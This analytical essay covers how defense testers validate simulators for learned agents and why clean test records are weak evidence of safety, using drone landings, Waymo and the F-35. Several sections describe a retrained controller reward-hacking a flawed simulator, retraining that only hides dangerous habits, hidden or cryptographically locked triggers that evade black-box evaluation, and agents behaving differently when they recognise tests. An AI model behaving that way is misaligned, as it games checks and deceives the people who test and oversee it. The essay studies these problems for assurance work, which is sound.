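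Five months later Michael Gilmore, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sent the services a memorandum, *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016). Gilmore had seen agencies accredit models after someone compared plots of live and simulated data by eye and judged them "close enough". He told the agencies to use formal statistical tests where possible and to state the range of conditions over which they would validate each model. He wrote that using a model outside the domain where testers had validated it was "extremely dangerous".

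A second memorandum followed in January 2017. According to *Statistical Methods Development Work for M&S Validation* (Miller, 2023), testers following the two memoranda should run a simulator throughout its range of conditions, summarize its outputs with a simpler statistical model, and quantify the uncertainty in its predictions.

In September 2024 the Department of Defense reissued Instruction 5000.61, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, which sets the general rule that an authority must accredit each simulator for a specific intended use. In December 2024 the department replaced both memoranda with Manual 5000.102, which sets out how testers must validate and accredit simulators for operational testing.

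### The procedure in Manual 5000.102

The manual applies whenever simulated results will replace live data that an operational or live-fire test requires. To illustrate the steps, suppose the Navy wants to use a simulator to judge how well a learned controller lands a drone on a moving ship.

The testers start by defining the intended use. For example, they might say the simulator will estimate how often this controller lands the drone inside a marked circle on the deck, in waves of up to three meters. "Simulating the drone" would be too broad. DOT&E's *M&S for Test and Evaluation* requires a new accreditation for each new use, even if another agency has already accredited the simulator for training pilots. Testers can reuse evidence from the earlier accreditation.

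Testers next select the response variables, which are the outputs they will compare with live data. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) recommends specific measures, such as the range at which a radar detects an aircraft, because live tests rarely yield enough data to estimate overall mission success. The Navy's testers choose to measure whether the drone lands inside the circle and how long the landing takes.

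They then list the conditions to vary, such as wave height, wind and daylight. They must also describe any factor that could significantly change the results but will be held fixed or is missing from the simulator. Testers can run enough simulations to cover the range of conditions densely. Miller shows why this helps with a simulator of paper airplanes, in which the distance flown has several peaks and ridges depending on the speed and angle of the throw. A typical live-test design is meant to detect broad trends and would miss these peaks and ridges, so Miller recommends spreading simulated runs across the whole range.

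The acceptance criteria are also set at the start, in an accreditation plan that states how much uncertainty is tolerable. Once the results are in, it is too easy to find a standard that they meet. Youngblood and colleagues found that the people who accredit simulators usually set their criteria too late and in too little detail. Criteria set early can still be bad. The National Research Council panel described a simulator that predicted which parts of a tank an Air Force weapon would damage. The Air Force's testers checked only whether the simulator had given a high probability of damage to the parts that the weapon damaged, so a simulator that predicted damage to every part would have scored well.

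After that, the testers plan the live trials. The conditions have to match those in the simulator and span as much of the envelope as possible, and the testers must state in the plan how much of it the live data will cover. They use a power analysis to determine how many trials they need. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. To calculate it, testers must first decide what size matters. In the Department of Defense guidebook's example, a new missile counts as an improvement only if it lands at least 5 meters closer to the target on average, and individual shots vary with a standard deviation of 10 meters. The smaller the difference is relative to the variation, the more shots the test needs.

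When the live results arrive, the testers compare them with the predictions, using formal statistical tests where they can. They then estimate the remaining uncertainty and report what it means for the intended use.

The service's operational test agency decides whether to accredit a simulator, except in live-fire tests of survivability and lethality, where the organization that runs the tests decides. The simulator's manager writes the validation plans and reports but doesn't make that decision. For programs on DOT&E's oversight list, the agency must accredit the simulator before the runs used in the evaluation, unless DOT&E's director grants a waiver. The director also approves the overall simulation strategy and independently analyzes the results.

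### Why tuning is not validating

In Manual 5000.102, the department forbids testers to validate a simulator with data that engineers used to create, fit or train it. Engineers can adjust many settings in a large simulator. If they adjust thirty settings until the simulator reproduces twenty live landings, the match doesn't show that the simulator would predict another landing, because they chose the settings to fit those twenty.

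Statisticians call this problem overfitting. The National Research Council panel found it in a common practice called model-test-model, in which engineers build a simulator, run some live tests and adjust the simulator to agree with them. The panel did not object to the adjustment, which makes good use of live data, but it recommended a second round of live tests afterward, in scenarios the engineers had not used. The drawback is that each live trial can be used either to adjust the simulator or to check it, but not both, and the program was trying to run fewer live trials.

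### Twenty live landings

Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will land inside the circle 90 percent of the time. The Navy then makes 20 live landings, and 16 of them (80 percent) succeed. A gap that size can easily arise by chance in such a small sample. If the true rate were 90 percent, 16 or fewer landings would succeed in 13 percent of such tests. The simulator therefore passes at the usual 5 percent threshold, where testers would reject it only at 15 or fewer successes.

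The pass is weak evidence. With 16 successes in 20 landings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 56 to 94 percent. That range includes the simulator's 90 percent, but also 60 percent, at which the drone would miss the circle on four landings in ten.

The table shows how often the live test would reject the simulator at different true success rates. With 100 landings, the testers reject the simulator if 84 or fewer succeed, which gives them about a 4 percent chance of rejecting an accurate one.

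| True success rate | Chance of rejection with 20 landings | Chance of rejection with 100 landings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the simulator is right) | 4% | 4% |
| 85% | 17% | 43% |
| 80% | 37% | 87% |
| 70% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If the real drone lands in the circle only 70 percent of the time, it misses three times as often as the simulator predicts. Even so, a test of 20 landings would fail to reveal the error about one time in four.

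A stricter acceptance criterion could require the testers to show that the true rate is within ten percentage points of the simulator's prediction. If the prediction were 90 percent, 18 successes in 20 would match it exactly but would not be enough, because the interval would run from 68 to 99 percent. With 90 successes in 100, the interval would run from 82 to 95 percent, and the simulator would meet the criterion.

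Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 landings, the test would usually reject the simulator if the true rate were 89 percent, even though few commanders would care about the difference. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense therefore treats a hypothesis test as a guide to the decision and leaves experts to judge whether a difference matters in practice.

How testers group the landings can matter as much as the number of landings. Suppose the Navy made ten of its landings in calm seas and ten in rough seas, and all ten succeeded in calm seas but only six in rough. The total is still 16 in 20, and the simulator still passes. But suppose it predicts 90 percent success in rough seas too. If that prediction were correct, six or fewer successes in ten would occur only 1.3 percent of the time. This is a good reason to reject the simulator for rough seas, but testers would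 miss it if they looked only at the pooled total. DOT&E lists averaging across conditions as a common pitfall of validation, along with relying only on data from the middle of the envelope.

### Where the live data stops

Testers can sometimes use a simulator a little beyond the live data. The National Research Council panel gave the example of a system tested both in cold weather with a quarter inch of rain an hour and in hot, dry weather. There is some reason to hope that a simulator could predict how it would perform on a mild day with light rain, since those conditions fall between the two tests. If none of the live tests included rain, predicting performance in rain would be risky. The panel also discussed extrapolating from one system to many, such as using data on a single vehicle to simulate a battle between groups. It expected this to work often but wanted experiments to confirm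 it.

The department's Manual 5000.102 tells testers to plan live trials that minimize extrapolation. Where live data is unavailable for a region, testers can vary the simulator's inputs to see which ones matter, compare it with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review its output. Sometimes a physical law justifies applying a result from one region to another. Testers must then report the limitations, and in some cases the lack of live data will prevent accreditation for that region.

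Running the simulator more often doesn't reduce systematic uncertainty, which the department's manual defines as uncertainty from a constant error of unknown size. More runs reduce only statistical uncertainty, which comes from random variation.

Suppose the drone's simulator leaves out the turbulent air behind the ship's tower, and the true success rate is 80 percent. After 1,000 simulated landings, the simulator's estimate is 90 percent, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. After a million, the estimate is still 90 percent, but the standard error has fallen to 0.03 points. The extra runs don't reduce the 10-point error caused by the missing turbulence, and importance sampling would only reach the same wrong estimate with fewer runs.

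The National Research Council panel concluded that a few additional live trials may often be more informative than many simulated ones. This is the testers' strongest argument against relying on a large number of simulated runs, since every run shares the simulator's errors.

### What changes with a learned agent

Testers choose the conditions of a run, but the agent's actions help determine which states the run passes through. When the Navy sets the waves and wind, the controller still determines how fast the drone is moving when it touches the deck. Engineers who had written the landing procedure by hand would know roughly what touchdown speeds to expect, but training can produce any way of landing that earns reward in the simulator, including ones the simulator's builders never considered.

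Suppose the controller that the Navy used for validation landed hard only about once in a thousand landings, and the simulator treated the landing gear as unbreakable. Nobody noticed this flaw, because gentle landings don't strain the gear and 20 live landings had only a 2 percent chance of including a hard one. Engineers then retrain the controller with a bonus for speed. The new policy cuts the motors two meters above the circle and lets the drone fall. In the simulator, it hits the circle more often and lands several seconds sooner, so both response variables improve, but on a real ship the gear would break.

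The testers could have followed every step of the procedure in the first validation. The simulator correctly predicted the first controller's success rate and landing time in every combination of waves and wind that they tried. But their evidence covered only the states that the first controller reached, and the second controller reaches others. Matching average performance is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate in states that contributed almost nothing to the average.

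A simulator can also agree with live results despite serious faults. The National Research Council panel described an Army comparison of the M1A1 tank with the newer M1A2. The M1A2 performed better in a purely computerized simulation but showed no improvement in a simulation with human operators, and a field test confirmed the second result. Yet the simulation with human operators represented terrain so poorly that crews couldn't hide their movements behind it. An agent trained there would have had no reason to learn to use cover and would not have been penalized for ignoring an enemy that did.

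Failure search makes the problem worse because it deliberately drives agents into unusual states. Such states are rare in live data, so a simulator is usually least well validated there. By the testers' rule, any failure or success observed in those states is a prediction that still needs checking.

The department's validation rules do not address this problem directly. Manual 5000.102 mentions artificial intelligence only as a tool that may help testers validate simulators, and the department covers AI systems in a separate manual. DOT&E comes closest when it warns against using results from outside the validated domain. Testers could apply that warning to learned agents if they defined the domain by the states an agent reaches as well as the conditions they set.

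### Predicting, testing live and refining

Defense testers can reply that the Navy should never have relied on the old validation, because the intended use named the first controller and a retrained controller is a different system. They can also point to the cycle that Manual 5000.102 requires throughout a program's life. Testers predict a result in the simulator, run a live test, use the difference to refine the simulator, and predict again.

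In the Navy's case, the testers would record the simulator's predictions for the new controller and then make a few live landings. The gear would break on the first hard landing. Engineers would correct the gear model and retrain the controller. The testers would then check the new predictions against fresh live landings, because the engineers had already used the earlier ones to correct the model.

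This reply is strongest for reward hacking that increases reward in ordinary conditions, because an agent that has learned such a trick will use it often. If the new controller drops the drone on half of its landings, five live landings have a 97 percent chance of including a drop. The reply is much weaker if the controller drops the drone only in a combination of wind and waves that occurs once in a thousand landings. The Navy would then need about 3,000 landings in typical conditions for a 95 percent chance of seeing a drop.

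Simulation can reduce that number by helping testers choose where to look. The National Research Council panel thought that this might be its greatest contribution to operational testing. A simulator used this way only has to rank conditions by how hard they are on the system, not predict performance accurately. If the ranking is wrong, testers waste a live trial but don't put a bad system into service. Testers can therefore follow their rule and still use failure search to find the conditions most likely to cause trouble, then run live trials to see whether the trouble is real.

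The ranking can still fail when the simulator scores a failure as a success. With unbreakable gear, a two-meter drop looks like an excellent landing, so a search for bad landings would never find it. Testers have a better chance of catching such failures if they also record the states each new policy reaches and compare them with the live data. Touchdown speeds far above any in the live landings would be a reason for a live trial even if nobody suspected the gear. But this works only for quantities testers record, and here they would have had to record touchdown speed without knowing that it mattered.

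The cycle of correcting the simulator and retraining the agent may not converge. Each correction changes what earns reward in the simulator, so retraining can lead the agent to new untested states. The Navy can avoid this by freezing the policy before the final rounds and refining only the simulator. Any later update to the policy would then call for new live trials.

Some failures are also too dangerous to stage. Testers will not crash a drone into a crowded flight deck to check whether the simulator predicted the damage correctly. The department allows simulation for such cases, so testers depend on it most where it is hardest to check. Manual 5000.102 offers a partial solution called structural validation, which means checking each part of the simulator and the connections between the parts. Engineers could discover the error without a ship by dropping the landing gear from two meters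 in a laboratory, but only if someone thought to test a drop that high.

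## The case that testing cannot show misbehavior is absent

Skeptics of testing see the landing gear as one case of a general problem. They accept that tests find faults and that live data improves simulators, but they deny that a clean test record can show an agent will not misbehave. Their arguments concern the number of trials, the practice of retraining an agent until it passes, and behavior that depends on something missing from the tests.

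### How much a clean record shows

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95 percent upper bound on *p*, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

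*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred clean runs therefore support a bound of 1 percent, and 3 million support a bound of one in a million. The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant average rate.

This much testing is practical for many purposes, but civil aviation has long used a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is not excessive, since it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that target would take 3 billion failure-free hours. Running continuously, one copy of the system would need about 342,000 years to accumulate those hours, and a thousand copies would need about 342 years.

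In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Testing a system that just met this target would take 10 billion hours, on average, to produce one failure. With 10,000 copies tested at once, it would still take 114 years.

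Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how much confidence a failure-free record justifies. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program, *t* hours without a failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of surviving the next 10,000 is about 9 percent. An observer can justify more confidence from the same record only by starting with more confidence in the program. In one of their examples, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the program will probably run for a million without failing must nearly believe that before testing begins.

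Fixing faults as testing finds them doesn't remove the difficulty, because the common faults turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers removed six bugs from a program and cut its failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would meet their target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

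### Whether simulators can supply the hours

A thousand computers, each running a simulator a thousand times faster than real time, could cover 3 billion hours in 125 days. Butler and Finelli doubted that accelerated testing would help, because designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have, which leaves little for running tests faster. The speed of OpenAI's hide-and-seek simulator shows that this objection has weakened.

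The bound still applies only to failures in the simulator. When an assumption might be false, Littlewood and Strigini suggest a cautious rule: count the system as failing whenever the assumption fails. Suppose the Navy assumes that its simulator includes everything that matters to a drone landing, but something it left out matters once in a million flying hours. By this rule, the Navy can't claim a failure rate below one in a million hours, however many hours it simulates. To show that such surprises occur less than once in a billion hours, it would need 3 billion hours of real flight without one.

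### Driving

Self-driving cars are the best test of the statistical argument because companies have now driven them far enough to check its predictions. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive to demonstrate its safety. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

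| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

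The 275 million miles come from the 3/*n* rule, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to drive that far and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, too few for a meaningful comparison of injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

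Ten years later, the mileage is about 200 times larger. Sataua's Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026. Waymo puts the total at 271.3 million, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths.

Driving 275 million miles is enough to settle the question about deaths only if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one category, so its published rates don't show which requirement applies.

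Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries. At the human rate on comparable roads, they would have been in about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death and about 1,020 with any reported injury. They were in about 3 and about 180, respectively, and chance can't explain differences of that size. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found a benefit, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million autonomous miles.

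The safety benefit of Waymo vehicles varies with the place and the measure. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), the institute found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, the largest reduction was in San Francisco, at 90 percent.

Crash rates also miss misbehavior that happens not to hurt anyone. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already restricted freeway driving and made corrections after similar incidents in May. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these incidents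 did not worsen the injury figures. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

Averages over 271 million miles are weak evidence about rare situations. If a situation occurs once in a million miles, the fleet has met it about 271 times. Even if the cars handled all of those encounters correctly, by the 3/*n* rule the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.1 percent per encounter.

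Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so older miles may not describe the current system. Suppose the current version had driven 10 million miles without a death. That record alone would support an upper bound no lower than 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human average. Most people would also give some weight to the earlier versions' miles, but how much depends on a judgment about how similar the versions are, which the 3/*n* rule can't supply.

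The statistical argument is therefore about how many miles of driving are needed. Waymo has now driven enough to answer questions about injuries that nobody could answer in 2016. But it collected these miles by carrying passengers, so the evidence came after the decision to deploy.

### Retraining until the agent passes

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test results did not influence the agent. In practice, developers who see an agent fail usually retrain it, test it again, and release the version that passes, so the test results help shape the released agent.

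Suppose half of all newly trained policies have a dangerous habit. A safe policy always passes the test. A dangerous one passes 10 percent of the time, because the test happens to miss the habit. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a policy is dangerous after it passes on its first attempt is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9 percent

Now suppose the developers retrain every policy that fails, using the failed runs as training data, until it passes. Retraining may remove the habit, or it may only stop the habit from showing in the tested situations. Say that it removes the habit in two cases out of three. Out of 1,000 policies, the results are:

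| | Passed on first attempt | Passed only after retraining | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Dangerous | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Share dangerous | 9% | 33% | 20% |

Every retrained policy eventually passes, whether or not it still has the habit. By Bayes' rule, the final pass therefore provides no evidence about whether the habit remains. Retraining raised the number of safe policies from 500 to 800. But a regulator who saw 1,000 passes and applied the first-attempt figure would expect about 91 dangerous policies, when there are 200.

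This happens because the developers let the test results shape the agent, not because they test repeatedly. If they discarded each failed policy and trained a new one from scratch without using the results, the policy that finally passed would still have only a 9 percent chance of being dangerous.

The proportion of habits that retraining merely hides is a made-up figure here, and the real proportion surely varies from case to case. But KataGo still lost to new ring attacks after retraining, which shows that the proportion isn't always zero.

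Ordinary software has a milder version of the problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be running the program for a long time afterward without a failure. Programmers can confine most repairs to a few lines of code, but retraining adjusts weights throughout a neural network, so there is less reason to carry over confidence from the previous version.

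### Behavior that depends on a missing cue

According to the statistical argument, testers can gain more confidence by doing more runs. That stops working if the agent misbehaves only in response to a cue that the tests don't contain.

Suppose the Navy's controller lands gently unless its camera picks up a pattern of glare from salt on the lens, in which case it cuts the motors. The simulator doesn't render salt, so on every simulated landing this controller does exactly what a safe one would do. Even ten billion simulated landings would not reveal the fault. The reaction to salt could arise even if training never rewarded it, because a neural network produces some output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its training.

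A bridge that holds 40 tons will almost certainly hold 30, so one test covers many lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini emphasize that software lacks this continuity, and that its failures come more from particular combinations of events than from too much of some measurable stress.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) formalizes this argument for models whose outputs depend on a hidden internal variable that is rare in tests and common in deployment. A black-box evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. If the expected number of tests that trigger the behavior (the number of tests times the chance that a single test triggers it) stays below a fixed limit, no such evaluator can reliably estimate the risk in deployment, however it analyzes the results.

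With 10,000 tests and a trigger that appears in one test out of 10,000 on average, *m*ε is 1, and there is a 37 percent chance that no test contains the trigger. In that case, a dangerous model and a safe one give identical results. The chance is 90 percent at *m*ε = 0.1 and 5 percent at *m*ε = 3, which matches the 3/*n* rule. But the trigger may be far more common in deployment than in testing. If it appears in half of all real uses, 10,000 clean tests would give an upper bound of 0.03 percent for an agent that misbehaves 50 percent of the time. That bound would be correct under the test conditions but would understate the real rate by a factor of more than 1,600.

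A further result uses trapdoor one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. If the trigger for unsafe behavior depends on such a secret, a deployment environment that holds the secret can set off the behavior. An evaluator without the secret can't distinguish the model from a safe one in feasible computing time, except with negligible probability. Random sampling fails in this case, and so does failure search, because it needs some signal that it is getting closer to a failure.

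These are worst-case results, so they don't establish how often training produces such agents. Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a cryptographic lock by accident, so that result is more relevant to sabotage. Accidental cues like the salt are more plausible. Testers can include such a cue in more of their tests, but only if they have thought of it. For example, putting salt on the lens in every tenth test raises ε from almost nothing to 0.1.

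### What defenders of testing can reply

Defenders of testing can accept all of this and reply that assurance doesn't require proof. Regulators approve aircraft, drugs and bridges without proof that they will never fail. *Fundamental Limits* itself presents its results as a guide to when testing needs other safeguards alongside it, including constraints on a model's architecture, inspection of its internals, and monitoring after deployment. Waymo describes its crash data as a record of past performance and judges readiness with a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several kinds of evidence. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot programs and rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

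Skeptics answer that a regulator can also lower the standard without admitting it. Littlewood and Strigini made this complaint about civil aviation, where the certification guidelines set no numerical limits on software errors, because nobody could verify that software met them, and relied on good practice and documentation instead. Aircraft software might still meet the one-in-a-billion target, but certification would not show that it did. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar problem in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, which recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

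A better answer is to require less reliability from the agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate protection. Under the 3/*n* rule, a one-in-10,000 claim requires 30,000 trials without a failure, which is a feasible number to run.

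For learned agents, the separate protection could be runtime assurance, in which a simpler trusted monitor takes over when the agent is about to break a safety limit. If the agent approaches a limit once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those events, the combined system fails once in 100 million hours. Confirming that rate by testing the combined system directly would take 300 million hours without a failure.

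That multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the agent needs it than at other times. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested a similar assumption. Programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran every version on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have, partly because an input that is hard for one program tends to be hard for others. Similarly, if a drone and its monitor share a camera, salt on the camera could cause both to fail.

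Evidence about how developers built an agent, or about its internal structure, can supplement test counts, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it usually adds less than people hope. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, an observer with no other information should still put the chance that the next system falls short at 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of error, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, so a proof about the drone's controller would be no better than its description of the ship.

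Structural evidence is more valuable when the simulation lacks a relevant cue, because running more tests there adds nothing. An engineer who could trace how the controller uses its camera might discover that it reacts to glare without ever testing it with a salty lens.

Held-out tests are the obvious way to counter selection. Suppose an independent team gives the 1,000 policies a new test that the developers never saw, and it catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones. Twenty dangerous policies and 800 safe ones pass, so the share of dangerous policies falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent. If the new test uses the same simulator and similar situations, it might catch only half, and the share would be 11 percent. A test also stops being held out once developers retrain on its results. A testing authority therefore needs a supply of new tests and a record of how many times each agent has failed.

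### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts about agents and simulators that these arguments cannot establish. Defense testers expect that a simulator that has predicted live results across a range of conditions will keep predicting them within that range. Skeptics think its record covers only the behavior that earlier agents showed. Past programs that used validated simulators and encountered unforeseen behavior are evidence on this question.

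The two sides also disagree about fidelity gaps, the differences between a simulation and the real world. Advocates of failure search can tolerate gaps that produce false alarms, since a live trial will show that the failure isn't real. Gaps that hide failures are much worse for their case, because engineers don't schedule live trials for failures that never appeared in simulation. The strength of each view depends on how often each kind of gap occurs and whether engineers can tell which kind they have.

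The argument from missing cues is mostly a theoretical worry if agents rarely respond to differences between tests and real use. But if capable agents often recognize tests and behave differently in them, it is the skeptics' most serious argument, because testers trying to add realism would have to remove every cue the agent could use.

Advocates and skeptics also disagree about whether misbehavior found in simulation predicts what agents do in the world. An agent that misbehaves in a contrived scenario might have a real tendency to do so, or it might only be reacting to the contrivance. Researchers can find out by recording predictions before deployment and comparing them with what the agents then do.

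## What defense testing history shows

Defense testers have combined simulators with live trials for decades, so past weapons programs offer evidence on whether the combination catches surprising behavior. The two main examples are the F-35 fighter and the Patriot air-defense system. Neither learned its behavior; engineers wrote the rules that the F-35 uses to combine its sensor data and that a Patriot battery uses to identify objects on its radar. The surprises came from unrepaired faults and conditions nobody had planned for. A learned agent can also surprise testers with a strategy it found in training.

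### Why the F-35 needed a simulator

The F-35 is a US stealth fighter designed to survive modern air defenses. Its initial operational test had to show whether it could, but US test ranges had too few modern defenses to test it against. Gilmore (2016), then the Pentagon's test director, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about five years of work to improve the ranges. Without that work, the test would have left out advanced defenses that other countries had already fielded.

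Even the improved ranges didn't fully reproduce wartime conditions. Testers had 16 emulators of modern air-defense radar signals, but supporting aircraft couldn't jam them as they would jam real radars in a war. DOT&E (2024) also listed the density of threat signals among the limitations of the open-air trials.

The program therefore needed the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. Pilots sit in cockpits connected to a shared virtual battle, and the simulator runs the aircraft's software in a Lockheed Martin digital model called F-35 In-A-Box. In 2020 DOT&E said the simulator was the only place to evaluate the F-35 adequately, apart from combat against a major military power.

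The testers needed the simulator most in the conditions for which they had the least live data. DOT&E told them to fly the real aircraft on instrumented ranges and validate the simulator against those flights. It warned that without such data, the simulator could mislead acquisition officials, troops and Congress. But the flights could check the models only in conditions the ranges could produce, so the simulator's results for a battle against many modern defenses at once were still extrapolations.

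### Eight years of preparation

Lockheed Martin was originally responsible for the simulator, which it called the Verification Simulation. According to *Pentagon Tester Warns Against F-35 Block Buy*, an article from the watchdog group POGO, the simulator was supposed to replace the hardest and most expensive flight tests, in which large formations of F-35s would face dense defenses. In 2015 the F-35 program office transferred the work to a government team from its own staff and Naval Air Systems Command.

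The program office expected the new simulator to be ready in 2017. In its 2021 annual review, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the test office DOT&E reported that the schedule had since slipped by nearly a year every year. The government team had underestimated the work of integrating and accrediting such a complex simulator. Three research institutions reviewed the project in 2021 and concluded that it needed more money and staff. The government also still depended on Lockheed Martin for the aircraft model, and licensing problems with that model delayed later updates.

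Much of the difficulty lay in getting separate models to work together. DOT&E's 2022 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* reports that, by October of that year, the accreditation authority expected to accept 74 percent of the validation packages for individual components. The team was by then concentrating on whether the models interacted correctly, and DOT&E expected this work to reveal more deficiencies. For emergent misbehavior, checking interactions matters more than checking components, because a radar model and a missile model can each match live data and still produce a false result together, for instance if one passes its data to the other too late.

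In late 2022, the F-35 test team recommended a "non-traditional" approach to validation, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test center. Members of the test team joined the validation team and took over overall management of the simulator. This sped up accreditation but weakened a safeguard, because the Pentagon's usual procedure separates the people who manage a simulator from those who decide whether to accredit it. A separate review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, gave some protection against this conflict of interest.

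### The trials of September 2023

On 1 September 2023, the test's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations". It still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements, according to the 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. These affected the aircraft model, the simulated battlespace, and the models of enemy and friendly systems. DOT&E reviewed the steps the testers had taken to limit their effects and approved the trials. Pilots completed all 64 trials by 21 September.

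Those trials made up 42 percent of the mission trials that the test plan required. The table compares them with the open-air trials for the F-35's primary missions. It gives a range for the open-air cruise-missile trials because DOT&E counted them by aircraft variant, and two variants may have flown in the same trial.

| Mission | Open-air trials | Simulator trials |
|---|---|---|
| Combined attack on enemy aircraft, air defenses and ground targets | 20 | 31 |
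| Attack on air defenses only | 4 | 0 |
| Defense against crewed aircraft | 10 | 11 |
| Defense against cruise missiles | 4 to 6 | 22 |

The number of deficiencies is a poor measure of how wrong the results could be, because a missing feature might have no effect on a trial, while a single error in a missile model could decide every battle. The simulator team had given priority to deficiencies that would make trials invalid, and by October 2022 it had only two required fixes left. Testers can also work around a deficiency they know about, so unnoticed errors, which no count includes, are more dangerous.

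### What the accreditation covered

The accreditation allowed the Pentagon to use the simulator's results in only one evaluation, that of the F-35's Block 3F configuration. In DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the director wrote that the simulator had made adequate testing of the aircraft possible. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

Some of that evaluation's results had limited value. DOT&E found that limitations in the cruise-missile defense trials, which made up 22 of the 64, had prevented testers from assessing the F-35's performance in that mission from start to finish, either in the open air or in the simulator. That mission also depended most heavily on simulation. Another model, used for virtual threats, assumed that the aircraft's sensors tracked targets perfectly. Testers lacked the data to make it more realistic because safety rules had restricted the validation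 flights.

The accreditation did not cover later versions of the aircraft's software. DOT&E noted that the simulator was not configured for them either, and testers did not use it to evaluate the next two versions they flew. In August 2024, engineers began installing an updated aircraft model in the simulator for a newer version. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon planned to accredit the simulator for that version in early fiscal year 2027, about three years after the original trials.

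This caution was reasonable. During fiscal year 2025, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the newer version, many of them for functions that had worked in earlier versions. If a programmer's change to one function can break another, a validation result for the old version is weak evidence about the new one.

The public can't easily judge whether the simulator revealed any surprising behavior because DOT&E's full report is classified. Outsiders have only a redacted version, which POGO obtained through a freedom of information request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024). Live tests did show that the F-35's gun could not hit its targets because of faults in its design and installation. The models used to predict the gun's effects also couldn't represent sand, soil or concrete.

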